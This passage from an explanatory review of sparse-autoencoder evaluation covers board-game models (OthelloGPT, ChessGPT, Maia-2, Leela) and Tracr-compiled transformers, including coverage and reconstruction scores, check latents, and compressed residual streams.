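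$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}}{\sum_{x}\sum_i f_i(x)^{p_{s+1}}}$$

The outer sums run over the most recent batches of activations. For example, if lowering $p$ raises the sum from 40 to 50, $\lambda$ falls by a fifth and the total penalty stays the same.

They compared this method with the gated SAE, which addresses shrinkage by changing the encoder. One part of a gated encoder determines which latents are active, another part computes how strong they are, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. This takes about 50% more computation each time the autoencoder runs. Because p-annealing changes only the penalty, they could also combine the two methods.

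Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the number $\gamma$ for which the reconstructions divided by $\gamma$ are closest to the real activations. A value of 1 means no shrinkage, and they report about 0.80 for the Othello dictionaries. Gated and p-annealed dictionaries had similar values, both closer to 1 than those of the standard dictionaries.

### Differences between dictionaries that L0 and loss recovered miss

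The clearest example is that standard dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better than those with 4,096 at the same L0 on both coverage and board reconstruction. L0 and loss recovered did not show this advantage. Karvonen and colleagues had expected it because a larger dictionary has more room for separate features, so the result is also a check on the new scores.

Larger dictionaries score higher on coverage partly because of how it is defined. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, so adding latents to an existing dictionary can raise the score but can't lower it. Extra latents can lower the board reconstruction score by adding false alarms, so the larger dictionaries' improvement on that metric is more convincing.

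The results are less clear for the training methods. p-annealing consistently improved standard dictionaries on coverage, L0 and loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues say in one passage that p-annealed dictionaries have coverage comparable to gated ones, and in another that they clearly improve on gated ones on the new scores. In his post, Karvonen writes that p-annealed dictionaries usually did best, but his example there is chess. The evidence is a set of scatter plots with one point per dictionary and no statistical test, so it supports p-annealing over the standard penalty more firmly than over gating.

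It is a little surprising that p-annealing improves coverage, because it should encourage latents for combinations of squares, which lower coverage. In the earlier example with two squares, a dictionary with a latent for "A and B" had a penalty 18% lower than a dictionary with separate latents for A and B. At $p = 0.2$ it is 28% lower, because the penalty then depends mainly on how many latents are active. The benefits of p-annealing must have outweighed this effect. It may remove weak, stray activations, which would otherwise count as false alarms.

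The new scores mostly agree with the old ones about which range of settings is best. As researchers allow more active latents, loss recovered rises steeply and then levels off. Coverage and board reconstruction were highest around the bend in this curve, where a dictionary reconstructs activations well with few latents. Karvonen and colleagues also found the latents there easiest to interpret by hand. Researchers can therefore use L0 and loss recovered to help find a sensible range of settings, but not to tell which dictionary within that range has the better latents.

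Both new scores measure only part of a dictionary. Coverage uses at most one latent for each of the 128 properties, which is under 2% of a dictionary with 8,192 latents. The rest could be correct latents for legal moves or meaningless. Board reconstruction uses more latents but ignores any that are not precise about at least one disc. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that many of their latents reflected superficial facts, such as which token had just appeared, and these latents do not affect coverage.

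### Eight architectures at similar sparsity

Because both scores vary with L0, differences between dictionary types can easily reflect differences in sparsity. Cao and colleagues trained eight types at their default settings and got L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so they looked for a common L0 at which to compare them.

For each of the eight dictionary types, Cao and colleagues chose the dictionary with the best equally weighted average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. The mean L0 of these eight dictionaries was 219. They then replaced each one with the dictionary of the same type whose L0 was closest to 219, regardless of its scores. The final L0 values ranged from 184 to 260. Cao and colleagues used the same layer as Karvonen and colleagues, but call it layer 5 because they count from zero.

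Four of the eight types were the standard and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. The others were TopK, BatchTopK, SpaDE and a new variant of SpaDE. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated position can use more latents than a simple one. In SpaDE and its variant, each latent has a prototype and responds according to how close the activation is to that prototype. SpaDE measures closeness by distance, and the variant uses the angle between the vectors.

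Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 when the dictionaries shared a target L0 of about 219, so sparsity alone does not determine how well precise latents preserve the board. It is less certain that architecture explains the differences, because the dictionaries were also trained differently. The shared target also puts some types at a disadvantage, since a type that works best at an L0 of 100 is scored at the higher L0. The angle-based variant could not reach the target at any setting, with a maximum L0 of about 184.

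The evaluation games may introduce a small bias too. Othello has four possible first moves, equivalent by symmetry, so each should open a quarter of random games. In the collection Cao and colleagues used, which comes from Karvonen's project, one move opens only 10.8% of games because the file is in alphabetical order and stops at a size limit. They warn that averages over squares may reflect this imbalance. All eight dictionaries were scored on the same games, so the imbalance should affect their ranking less than their absolute scores.

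### Detecting illegal moves

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their scores do not measure whether latents are useful for anything else. Cao and colleagues tried using latents to detect an illegal move from the network's activations without training on labelled examples.

Their detector relies on how far the activation moves from one token to the next. If $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, the step length is

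$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Step lengths vary over the course of a game, so they standardised each one with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the same move number in legal games, and reversed the sign so that a short step gives a high value:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The final score compares the four values from move $t$ onwards with the four before it:

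$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\left(\frac{g_t + g_{t+1} + g_{t+2} + g_{t+3}}{4} - \frac{g_{t-4} + g_{t-3} + g_{t-2} + g_{t-1}}{4}\right)$$

If the earlier values average 0 and the later ones 0.7, the score is 1.41 × 0.7 = 0.99. A high score means the steps became unusually short at move $t$.

The test used two copies of each of 500 legal games. It replaced a single move between moves 10 and 34, using an illegal move in one copy and a different legal move in the other. All later moves stayed the same, even if they no longer fit the board. The legal copy serves as a control because it contains the same kind of disruption.

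On the raw activations, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. It did better when the illegal move was on an empty square but trapped no discs (0.76) than when it was on an occupied square (0.60). To test the dictionaries, Cao and colleagues measured the step length between successive sets of latent activations instead of raw ones. Several dictionaries improved on the raw activations, and the gated SAE without p-annealing did best, at about 0.75.

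The results are modest. On raw activations, the detector still classified 37% of the legal replacements as illegal at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. A linear probe trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.94 in a separate test, so the activations contain far more information about legality than the detector extracts. The figure of 0.75 is also slightly inflated because it is the best of eight results on the same games.

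The experiment doesn't establish that dictionaries with better board scores are better at detecting illegal moves. Cao and colleagues ranked the eight dictionaries by AUROC but did not compare that ranking with coverage or board reconstruction. Even if they had, eight dictionaries would provide little evidence, since a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. They had already computed both board scores for 257 configurations to choose the eight, and running the detector on all 257 would be a much stronger test.

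## Chess dictionaries: pieces, pins and forks

Othello has only one kind of piece, and OthelloGPT learned from random moves. Karvonen and colleagues also applied coverage and board reconstruction to a network trained on chess. In chess, they could test for facts about single pieces and for relations between several pieces, such as pins and forks.

### A network that reads chess notation

ChessGPT is a network with the same architecture as OthelloGPT, trained on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. It reads the usual written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. "e4" means that a pawn moves to e4, and "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The text doesn't include the board or the rules, but ChessGPT predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board from its activations.

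In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen argues that chess is closer to natural language than Othello is. People chose the chess moves, so a good prediction depends on the players as well as the position, and ChessGPT estimates the players' skill. The network also has to combine several characters into each chess move, whereas each Othello token is a complete move. Chess concepts range from common ones, such as check (an attack on the king), to rare ones, such as en passant (a special pawn capture). This range matters because autoencoders can miss rare features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data.

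The chess model reads single characters, which makes it less obvious where in the text to look for a representation of the board. After the "f" in "Nf3", the move is incomplete, so there is no definite position to compare the activations with. Some characters also carry little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took activations only at the period after each move number, when white is about to move.

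This choice also avoids a problem with perspective. Like OthelloGPT, ChessGPT mostly represents the board relative to the player to move. One latent fired for a knight on e2 when it was black's turn and for a knight on e7 when it was white's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the latent represents an opposing knight in the e column, one square in front of the opponent's back row. Under labels based on colour, these would be two unrelated facts. At the period, white is always the player to move, so labels based on colour agree with labels based on the player to move.

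### Pieces on squares

The main list has 768 properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour). The best scores after the sixth layer were:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best Othello dictionaries scored 0.52 for coverage and 0.95 for reconstruction, so the chess dictionaries recover less of the board. As in Othello, reconstruction is far higher than coverage. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this gap to latents that represent several pieces at once, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3.

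Karvonen's post describes one such latent. Whenever it is active, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. Above half of its maximum activation, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. The latent can therefore help reconstruct where both pieces are, but it would have low recall for either because knights and bishops stand on these squares in many other positions. It gives little information about black's pawns, which can be in many places when it is active. A reader asked whether the latent might track a particular opening at different stages, which would explain why these pieces appear together.

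### Scores for strategic properties

A second list covers relations between pieces and facts about the rules. It has 12 single yes-or-no properties and two sets of 64, one for the squares the opponent threatens and one for the squares the player can legally move to. Karvonen and colleagues chose these properties based on their own knowledge of chess and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero.

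In a fork, one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing its own king to capture. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player loses the right to it once the king or the rook has moved. An en passant capture is possible only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside the player's pawn.

The scores below are F1 scores, and those for dictionaries are the best that any dictionary reached:

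| Property | Probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Probe, random network | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Has the right to castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
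| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Squares open to a legal move | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Piece on a square | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
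| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

A single latent detects en passant opportunities with an F1 score of 0.90, which is impressive because they are rare and depend on two pawns and the latest move. In one game shown in Karvonen's post, an en passant latent fires only twice, both times when the player to move can capture en passant.

The row for pieces on squares differs from the earlier table, which gives 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Both tables are supposed to show the best dictionaries after the sixth layer. The scores for probes and for the random network are the same in both, so the tables probably use the same list of properties and the same scoring rules. The dictionaries most likely come from different trained sets. If so, the scores for strategic properties probably come from the weaker set, and the best dictionaries might do better on them.

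### When a low score counts against a dictionary

The coverage scores for forks and pins are only 0.38 and 0.33. Either the dictionaries missed these properties or ChessGPT does not represent them.

The probe scores help distinguish the two cases. For "can give check", the probe reaches 0.93, so the information is present in linear form, but coverage is only 0.54 and reconstruction 0.27. The dictionary evidently fails to make this fact readable, although the network may store it as many narrower facts about particular pieces and squares.

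The probes themselves reach only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, and they fall short of 0.95 on four other strategic properties. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that ChessGPT does not represent these properties linearly, and note that only further experiments could show whether it represents them at all. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen especially doubts that ChessGPT represents forks.

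However, an accurate probe can have a low F1 score if the property is rare. Suppose that 5% of positions contain a fork, and that a probe is right on 96% of positions with a fork and the same share of those without. In 1,000 positions, it finds 48 of the 50 forks but wrongly reports a fork in 38 other positions. Its precision is 48/86 = 0.56, its recall is 0.96 and its F1 score is 0.71, about the same as ChessGPT's fork probe. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect how rare forks are rather than how badly the network represents them.

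The probe scores may also be too low because the probes evidently did not use the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. On the random network, the probe for "can give check" scored 0.19 and the best latent scored 0.52. A latent that is always active would score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions, and a linear probe could match it by always predicting yes. The scores of 0.68 and 0.67 are therefore lower bounds on what a linear classifier could achieve.

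The labels may also be too general. ChessGPT must at least partly account for pins, since moving a pinned piece is usually illegal, but it could check each piece separately without computing "there is a pin somewhere on the board". Karvonen and colleagues found one latent that responds to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, wherever on the board this happens. Most pins arise in other ways, so even a perfect detector of this pattern would have low recall for pins in general.

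Editing the activation along the probe's fork direction, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello squares, could provide better evidence. If the predicted moves changed as they would for a real fork, the missing fork latent would be evidence against the dictionary.

### Facts that need little knowledge of the board

A high score can also mislead, because most pieces stay on their known starting squares early in a game. If each player has made two moves, with four different pieces moved and no captures, guessing the starting position places 28 of the 32 pieces correctly, for an F1 score of 0.88. A network can do this well by representing only how far into the text it is.

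Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect with a dictionary for the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. The dictionary's board reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they didn't, so they excluded these pieces from the chess scores. The score of the linear probes after the sixth layer fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when blank squares and pieces on their starting squares no longer counted.

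The exclusion may also lower the coverage score. Cao and colleagues reported that the Othello code keeps excluded properties in the average, where they can only contribute zero. If the chess code does the same, it divides by 832 properties. These include 64 excluded properties for blank squares, 32 excluded properties for pieces on their starting squares, and 32 that are never true because pawns never stand on the first or last row. A perfect dictionary would then score 704/832 = 0.85, and a score of 0.48 would become 0.57 after rescaling. Even if this correction applies, a wide gap would remain between dictionaries and probes.

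A good score on castling rights is also less impressive than it looks, because a linear probe reaches 0.89 on the random network, compared with 1.00 on the trained one. Castling appears in the text as a distinctive string of characters, and the right to castle becomes less common as the game goes on. The random network retains some information about the characters and their position, which is enough for a fairly good guess.

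As in Othello, coverage is therefore best judged against the random network. Coverage for "has a queen" is 0.96, but this is only 0.03 above the random network. The difference is 0.02 for "can give check", 0.08 for pins and 0.31 for forks. The difference for forks is larger than the 0.17 for castling rights, even though coverage for forks is less than half as high. The dictionary seems to have learned something related to forks. The differences for check and en passant are by far the largest, at 0.87 and 0.84.

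### Latents for check

Check is a special case because the notation marks it with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", so a latent could detect check without using the positions of any pieces. The random network scores only 0.13 for check, so its score does not reveal this shortcut.

Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, examined 30 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had identified as perfect classifiers of check. They did the project in five days and warn that it may contain bugs. They sorted the characters in 100 games into seven categories, such as periods, column letters and piece letters. They then recorded where each of the dictionary's roughly 3,900 working latents exceeded 20% of its maximum activation. Almost half were strongly active mainly in one category. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 check latents do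 not affect predictions at the period, where Karvonen and colleagues measured them.

Several of the latents that were active at the period distinguished between kinds of check:

- One responded to attacks by a knight.
- One responded to a rook or queen attacking from the side.
- Two responded to a rook or queen attacking from above the king, and their activations were highly correlated.
- One responded mainly to a bishop or queen attacking from the upper left.

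Almost all of these descriptions had exceptions, and many other latents had no simple description. In a comment, one of the researchers added that many of the latents fire only when there is a check but miss many checks. Coverage does not reveal this splitting, because one latent that detects check in general is enough for a high score.

Kutasov and Steinberg also tested whether the latents affect the network's predictions by setting all 30 to 30% of their maximum activation and passing the edited activation on to the later layers. A player in check is more likely to move the king, and a king move begins with the letter K. The edit sharply raised the score for K, whether or not the player was in check. It also raised the scores for some characters that cannot follow a period, probably because some of the latents belong to other parts of the notation.

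In their last experiment, Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the plus sign that marks a check. ChessGPT does not need the sign to recognise a check, since it predicted the sign about 97% of the time when the text stopped just before one. But with the sign deleted and the text continued to the next period, the 30 latents almost never fired, and the probability of a legal move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. They would have expected a larger drop if the network's choice of move had not depended on the check, so some information about the check probably remained outside the 30 latents.

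In ordinary games, check and the plus sign occur together, except in checkmate, which has its own sign, so scores on such games can't distinguish a latent for the state of the board from one for a recent character in the text. Deleting the sign shows that these latents depend heavily on it. But in the training games, a missing plus sign is strong evidence that there is no check, so the latents may reflect both that evidence and the position, rather than simply copying the sign. On the edited text, they would then accurately reflect the network's mistaken representation of the board.

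### Choosing a dictionary by its chess concepts

More recent work has used chess labels to select dictionaries as well as to evaluate them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a person with a given rating would play. Maia-2 receives the position directly instead of a list of moves, so finding the pieces in its activations would prove little. They asked whether the model plays worse at low ratings because it represents less about the position or because it uses the same information differently.

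They trained autoencoders on what the MLP in each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks adds to the residual stream. They chose among these using 93 labelled concepts rather than reconstruction error alone. The concepts were 64 piece locations and 29 other properties, including checks and open files (columns without pawns). For each concept, they took the AUROC of the best latent, and they kept the dictionary with the highest overall score. The selected dictionaries had 16,384 latents, the largest size they tried.

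Good agreement with the 93 concepts is no longer independent evidence for these dictionaries, just as Rehn and Sommer's fit to recorded neurons came partly from tuning. Jiao and colleagues used a separate list of 172 concepts for their main experiments. The two lists are similar in some ways, since both include open files and possible captures on key squares.

Linear probes detected the 172 concepts with an average accuracy of 96%, which hardly changed with the rating. Seventeen of the concepts are forks and pins by particular pieces. The result doesn't show that Maia-2 represents them better than ChessGPT does, because the probes were tested on equal numbers of positions with and without each concept. As the calculation for forks showed, an accuracy of 96% on balanced data can correspond to an F1 score of about 0.7 when the concept is rare.

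Jiao and colleagues then used the latents to change the network's play. They chose positions where Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. For each of 71 concepts, they multiplied the activations of the latents that best detected it. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Across the ratings where Maia-2 had been choosing the wrong move, the share of moves that failed to deal with the concept, for instance by leaving a threatened piece undefended, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%.

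Amplifying randomly chosen latents raised the share of best moves only to 16.3%, but this control may be too weak. Most latents in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any one position, so amplifying them has no effect. Amplifying latents that are active but unrelated to the concept would be a stricter control. Retraining the network's output layer raised the share to 82.8%, so amplifying the concept-related latents achieved about two-fifths of the improvement possible without changing the representation.

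### Writing a rule for each latent

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from the latents and looked for matching chess concepts. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without searching through possible continuations. The network has one token for each square, so a latent fires on particular squares rather than on the position as a whole. Each of their dictionaries takes the input of an MLP or attention layer and approximates that layer's output with a small number of active latents.

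For each of 21 latents, they examined the squares that activated it most, wrote a rule in code and measured the latent's precision and recall against it:

| Squares on which the latent should fire | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that the player's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
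| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square that the network's preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some latents to feature splitting, in which several latents each cover some cases of one concept. ChessGPT's check latents, which divide checks by attacker and direction, make this plausible. Confirming it would require finding the other latents and showing that they cover the remaining cases, much as board reconstruction does for pieces. Without that evidence, a recall of 1.7% could equally mean that the rule describes what the latent detects too broadly.

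In a blind comparison, three chess players also rated how consistent the activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. MLP latents averaged 4.15, attention-layer latents 3.73 and individual MLP neurons 2.05. The ratings support the view that the latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't test whether the players' interpretations were correct.

In one position with a checkmate in one move, Leela gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues removed latents and observed how the move probabilities and later latents changed. They traced the mating move's low probability to latents that gave too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn on g2.

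Starting from the latents revealed concepts that nobody had put on a list. But the 21 latents are selected examples, so their scores do not measure how many of the dictionary's other latents have a clear meaning, or how many chess concepts have no latent. Counting the concepts without a latent requires a list of concepts drawn up in advance, as measuring coverage does.

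## Tracr: transformers compiled from programs

Researchers choose which chess concepts to look for, and the network may not represent all of them. A compiled transformer avoids this problem because its weights are derived from a written program, so the program's variables are the network's features. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that produces such transformers, partly so that researchers could test interpretability methods on networks they already understand.

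### The RASP language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP so that its operations correspond to what transformer layers can do (*Thinking Like Transformers*, 2021). Most variables in a RASP program are sequences with one value per input position. Two are built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

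A program can build new sequences in two ways. The first, an elementwise operation, computes each value from the values at the same position. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. An MLP layer can do this, since it processes each position separately.

A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The `select` step produces a table of ones and zeros with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that could supply it. Suppose that the three positions of an input select all indices smaller than 2, 0 and 1 respectively. The first position selects indices 0 and 1, the second selects nothing, and the third selects index 0. The `aggregate` step then averages another sequence over the selected positions:

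$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ applied to } (4, 8, 6) \text{ gives } (6, 0, 4)$$

The first value is the average of 4 and 8.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that RASP allows only operations that can run at all positions in parallel, because transformers work this way. Weiss and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on several tasks and found that the RASP programs helped predict how many layers and attention heads the transformers needed. This suggests that RASP captures real constraints on transformers, but not that a trained transformer uses the same algorithm as the program.

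### Compiling a running fraction

The main example in the Tracr paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

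Tracr turns a program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program that shows which operations use the results of which others.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited. With at most three tokens, for instance, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate operations into attention heads.
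4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each variable is available before another operation needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others and reserved for that variable in every layer.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Variables can have one of two encodings. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single dimension that contains the number itself. The compiled example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions:

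| Variable | Dimensions | Encoding | Layer that writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` and a constant 1 | 12 in total | categorical, except for the constant | input embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | numerical | first MLP |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | numerical | second attention layer |

The third token of "xacx", a "c" with index 2, shows how the network runs the program. Its embedding has a 1 in the dimensions for "the token is c", "the index is 2" and the constant. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer. The first MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` at both x's and leaves it at 0 at the c.

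The second attention layer then computes the c's attention score for every position. The three positions with an index of at most 2 score 1, the final x scores 0, and a special token that marks the beginning of every input scores 1/2. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 and applies softmax, which gives weights of almost exactly 1/3 to the three positions that scored 1 and almost 0 to the other two. The attention head averages `is_x` with these weights, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. The second MLP does nothing, and the output layer reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

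The special token is necessary because attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to at least one position. When no other position scores 1, the special token has the highest score and receives all the attention.

Tracr cannot compile every RASP program directly. RASP lets a programmer combine two selectors with "or", but adding their scores in one head does not work. A position that satisfies both conditions would score 2, and a position that satisfies one would score 1. Multiplying the scores by 100 would then give the first position all the weight, so the head would act as "and" instead. Lindner and colleagues could still compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper after rewriting a few of the programs.

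### A complete list of features

The compiler specifies each variable's value for every input, its direction in the residual stream, and the weights that compute and use it, so researchers don't need probes or interventions to learn what a compiled network represents.

Errors in a dictionary are easier to identify for the compiled example than for a board-game model. The compiled example represents only its program's variables, so a latent that matches none of them is either a mixture or a mistake. A missing latent is also easier to interpret. If no latent matches `is_x`, the dictionary has missed a variable that the network certainly represents, whereas a dictionary for ChessGPT may lack a latent for forks because the model doesn't represent them.

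Researchers can also compare directions. The board-game scores measure only when a latent is active, so they can't always distinguish between two possible matches. In the compiled example, `is_x` and the dimension for "the token is x" carry the same information, so a latent that fires on every x and no other token has an F1 score of 1 for both. Researchers need the latent's direction to tell which one it matches.

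Even when the network is fully known, it can be unclear how to score a latent that mixes two variables. After the first MLP, `is_x` and "the token is x" are always active together, both at strength 1. The standard sparsity penalty therefore favours a single latent halfway between the two directions, which lowers the penalty at every x by 29%. It can favour one latent for two Othello squares for the same reason. Whether the mixture is an error is debatable, because the activations contain no example of one variable without the other. Training a dictionary on the MLP's output alone, as He and colleagues did for Othello, would avoid the problem because only `is_x` appears there.

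The constant is 1 at every position, so the autoencoder can absorb it into its bias and needs no latent for it. F1 requires a yes-or-no property, but `frac_prevs` varies between 0 and 1, so the correlation between the latent's activation and the variable would be a better measure.

### Why the test is easy as built

Anyone with the compiler's labels can interpret this network without a dictionary, because each of the 14 entries in the residual stream is one variable or one value of a variable. A dictionary of 14 latents that each copy one entry would match every direction perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the separation of the variables to categorical values and yes-or-no attention, which require variables to be perpendicular.

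Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment is unrealistic and that an interpretability tool might exploit it. They recommend treating evaluations on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also note that language models commonly make some next tokens more likely and others less likely instead of producing a definite answer, and that RASP cannot express this kind of computation.

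They suggest rotating the residual stream as one remedy, so that each variable spreads over many entries. This would defeat methods that examine entries one at a time, but it should make little difference to a sparse autoencoder. Rotating the activations and the latents' directions together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty, so the best dictionary for the rotated network is a rotated copy of the original. The variables would also still be perpendicular, so testing whether a dictionary can undo superposition requires a network with more variables than dimensions.

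### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues created such networks by compressing compiled ones. They used a matrix $W$ with $D$ rows, one for each original dimension, and a smaller number $d$ of columns. When a layer writes a vector $y$ of $D$ numbers, the compressed network stores $yW$, which has only $d$ numbers. When a later layer reads the residual stream, it multiplies by the transpose of $W$ to get $D$ numbers again:

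$$y \;\rightarrow\; yW \;\rightarrow\; yWW^{\top}$$

Each row of $W$ is the vector that represents one original dimension in the smaller space. If all rows were perpendicular and had length 1, later layers would read exactly what earlier ones had written. The smaller space has too few dimensions for this, so some rows must overlap or shrink. Suppose that `is_x` has the row (1, 0) and another variable has the row (0.6, 0.8). Writing a 1 into `is_x` then also produces a reading of 0.6 for the other variable. A variable with the row (0, 0) is lost.

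The same $W$ serves every layer. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained only $W$, minimising the average over inputs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{\text{layer } i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_i(x)\big)^2$$

The first term measures how far the compressed network's output is from the compiled network's. The second compares the outputs of each layer, $h_i$ in the compiled network and $\hat{h}_i$ in the compressed one, to encourage the compressed network to reach the same answer by the same computation. A run took one to four hours on two processor cores, so repeating the experiment takes little compute.

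The residual stream of the running-fraction network could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of performance, but the error grew below that. Lindner and colleagues examined $W$ for a version with 8 dimensions. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c had vanished, since the program uses only whether a token is x. "The token is x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had separate dimensions, although the first two overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry the same information. The dimensions for the indices were mapped to overlapping directions. This superposition does little harm because each position has only one index, so no two of these dimensions are ever active together.

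The superposition was mild, since at most 11 of the original dimensions shared the 8 new ones once the three lost tokens are excluded. Losing those tokens also shortens the list of features, because a dictionary for the compressed network should not have a latent for "the token is a".

### A different encoding after compression

Compression also changed how one network represented its variables. Lindner and colleagues compressed a transformer compiled from a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, stores the count as `target_pos`, and moves the number to that position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the output is 1, 2, 3.

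The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from those of the compiled network. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.8 (vectors that point the same way score 1). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compiled network represents with a separate dimension for each possible position. The compressed network seems to represent it as a number along a single dimension instead.

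The compressed network therefore appears to follow the same steps with a different encoding, even though training penalised differences between layer outputs. As Lindner and colleagues note, this means the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth. A dictionary scored against the original labels would score lower for lacking a latent for "the target position is 2", even though the compressed network may not have such a feature.

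Compression can add the superposition that the uncompressed network lacks, but it may make that network's exact labels wrong. Researchers would have to check each compressed network before using it, for instance by comparing layer outputs as Lindner and colleagues did. A high similarity would justify taking the rows of $W$ as the true directions.

### Finding active components in four programs

Lindner and colleagues suggested that dictionary learning might reverse the superposition that compression creates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) instead applied autoencoders to compiled programs to find which attention heads a network uses for a task.

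The method starts with positive examples, on which the network needs the relevant attention heads to predict the next token, and negative examples, which are similar but have no correct answer. It trains an autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads and replaces each output with a code, the index of its most active latent. For each head, it then counts the codes that occur in positive examples but never in negative ones. Heads with a high count are the most likely to take part in the task.

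O'Neill and Bui tested the method on four programs from Tracr:

- reversing a list
- computing the running fraction of a given token
- sorting a list
- sorting a list by how often each token occurs

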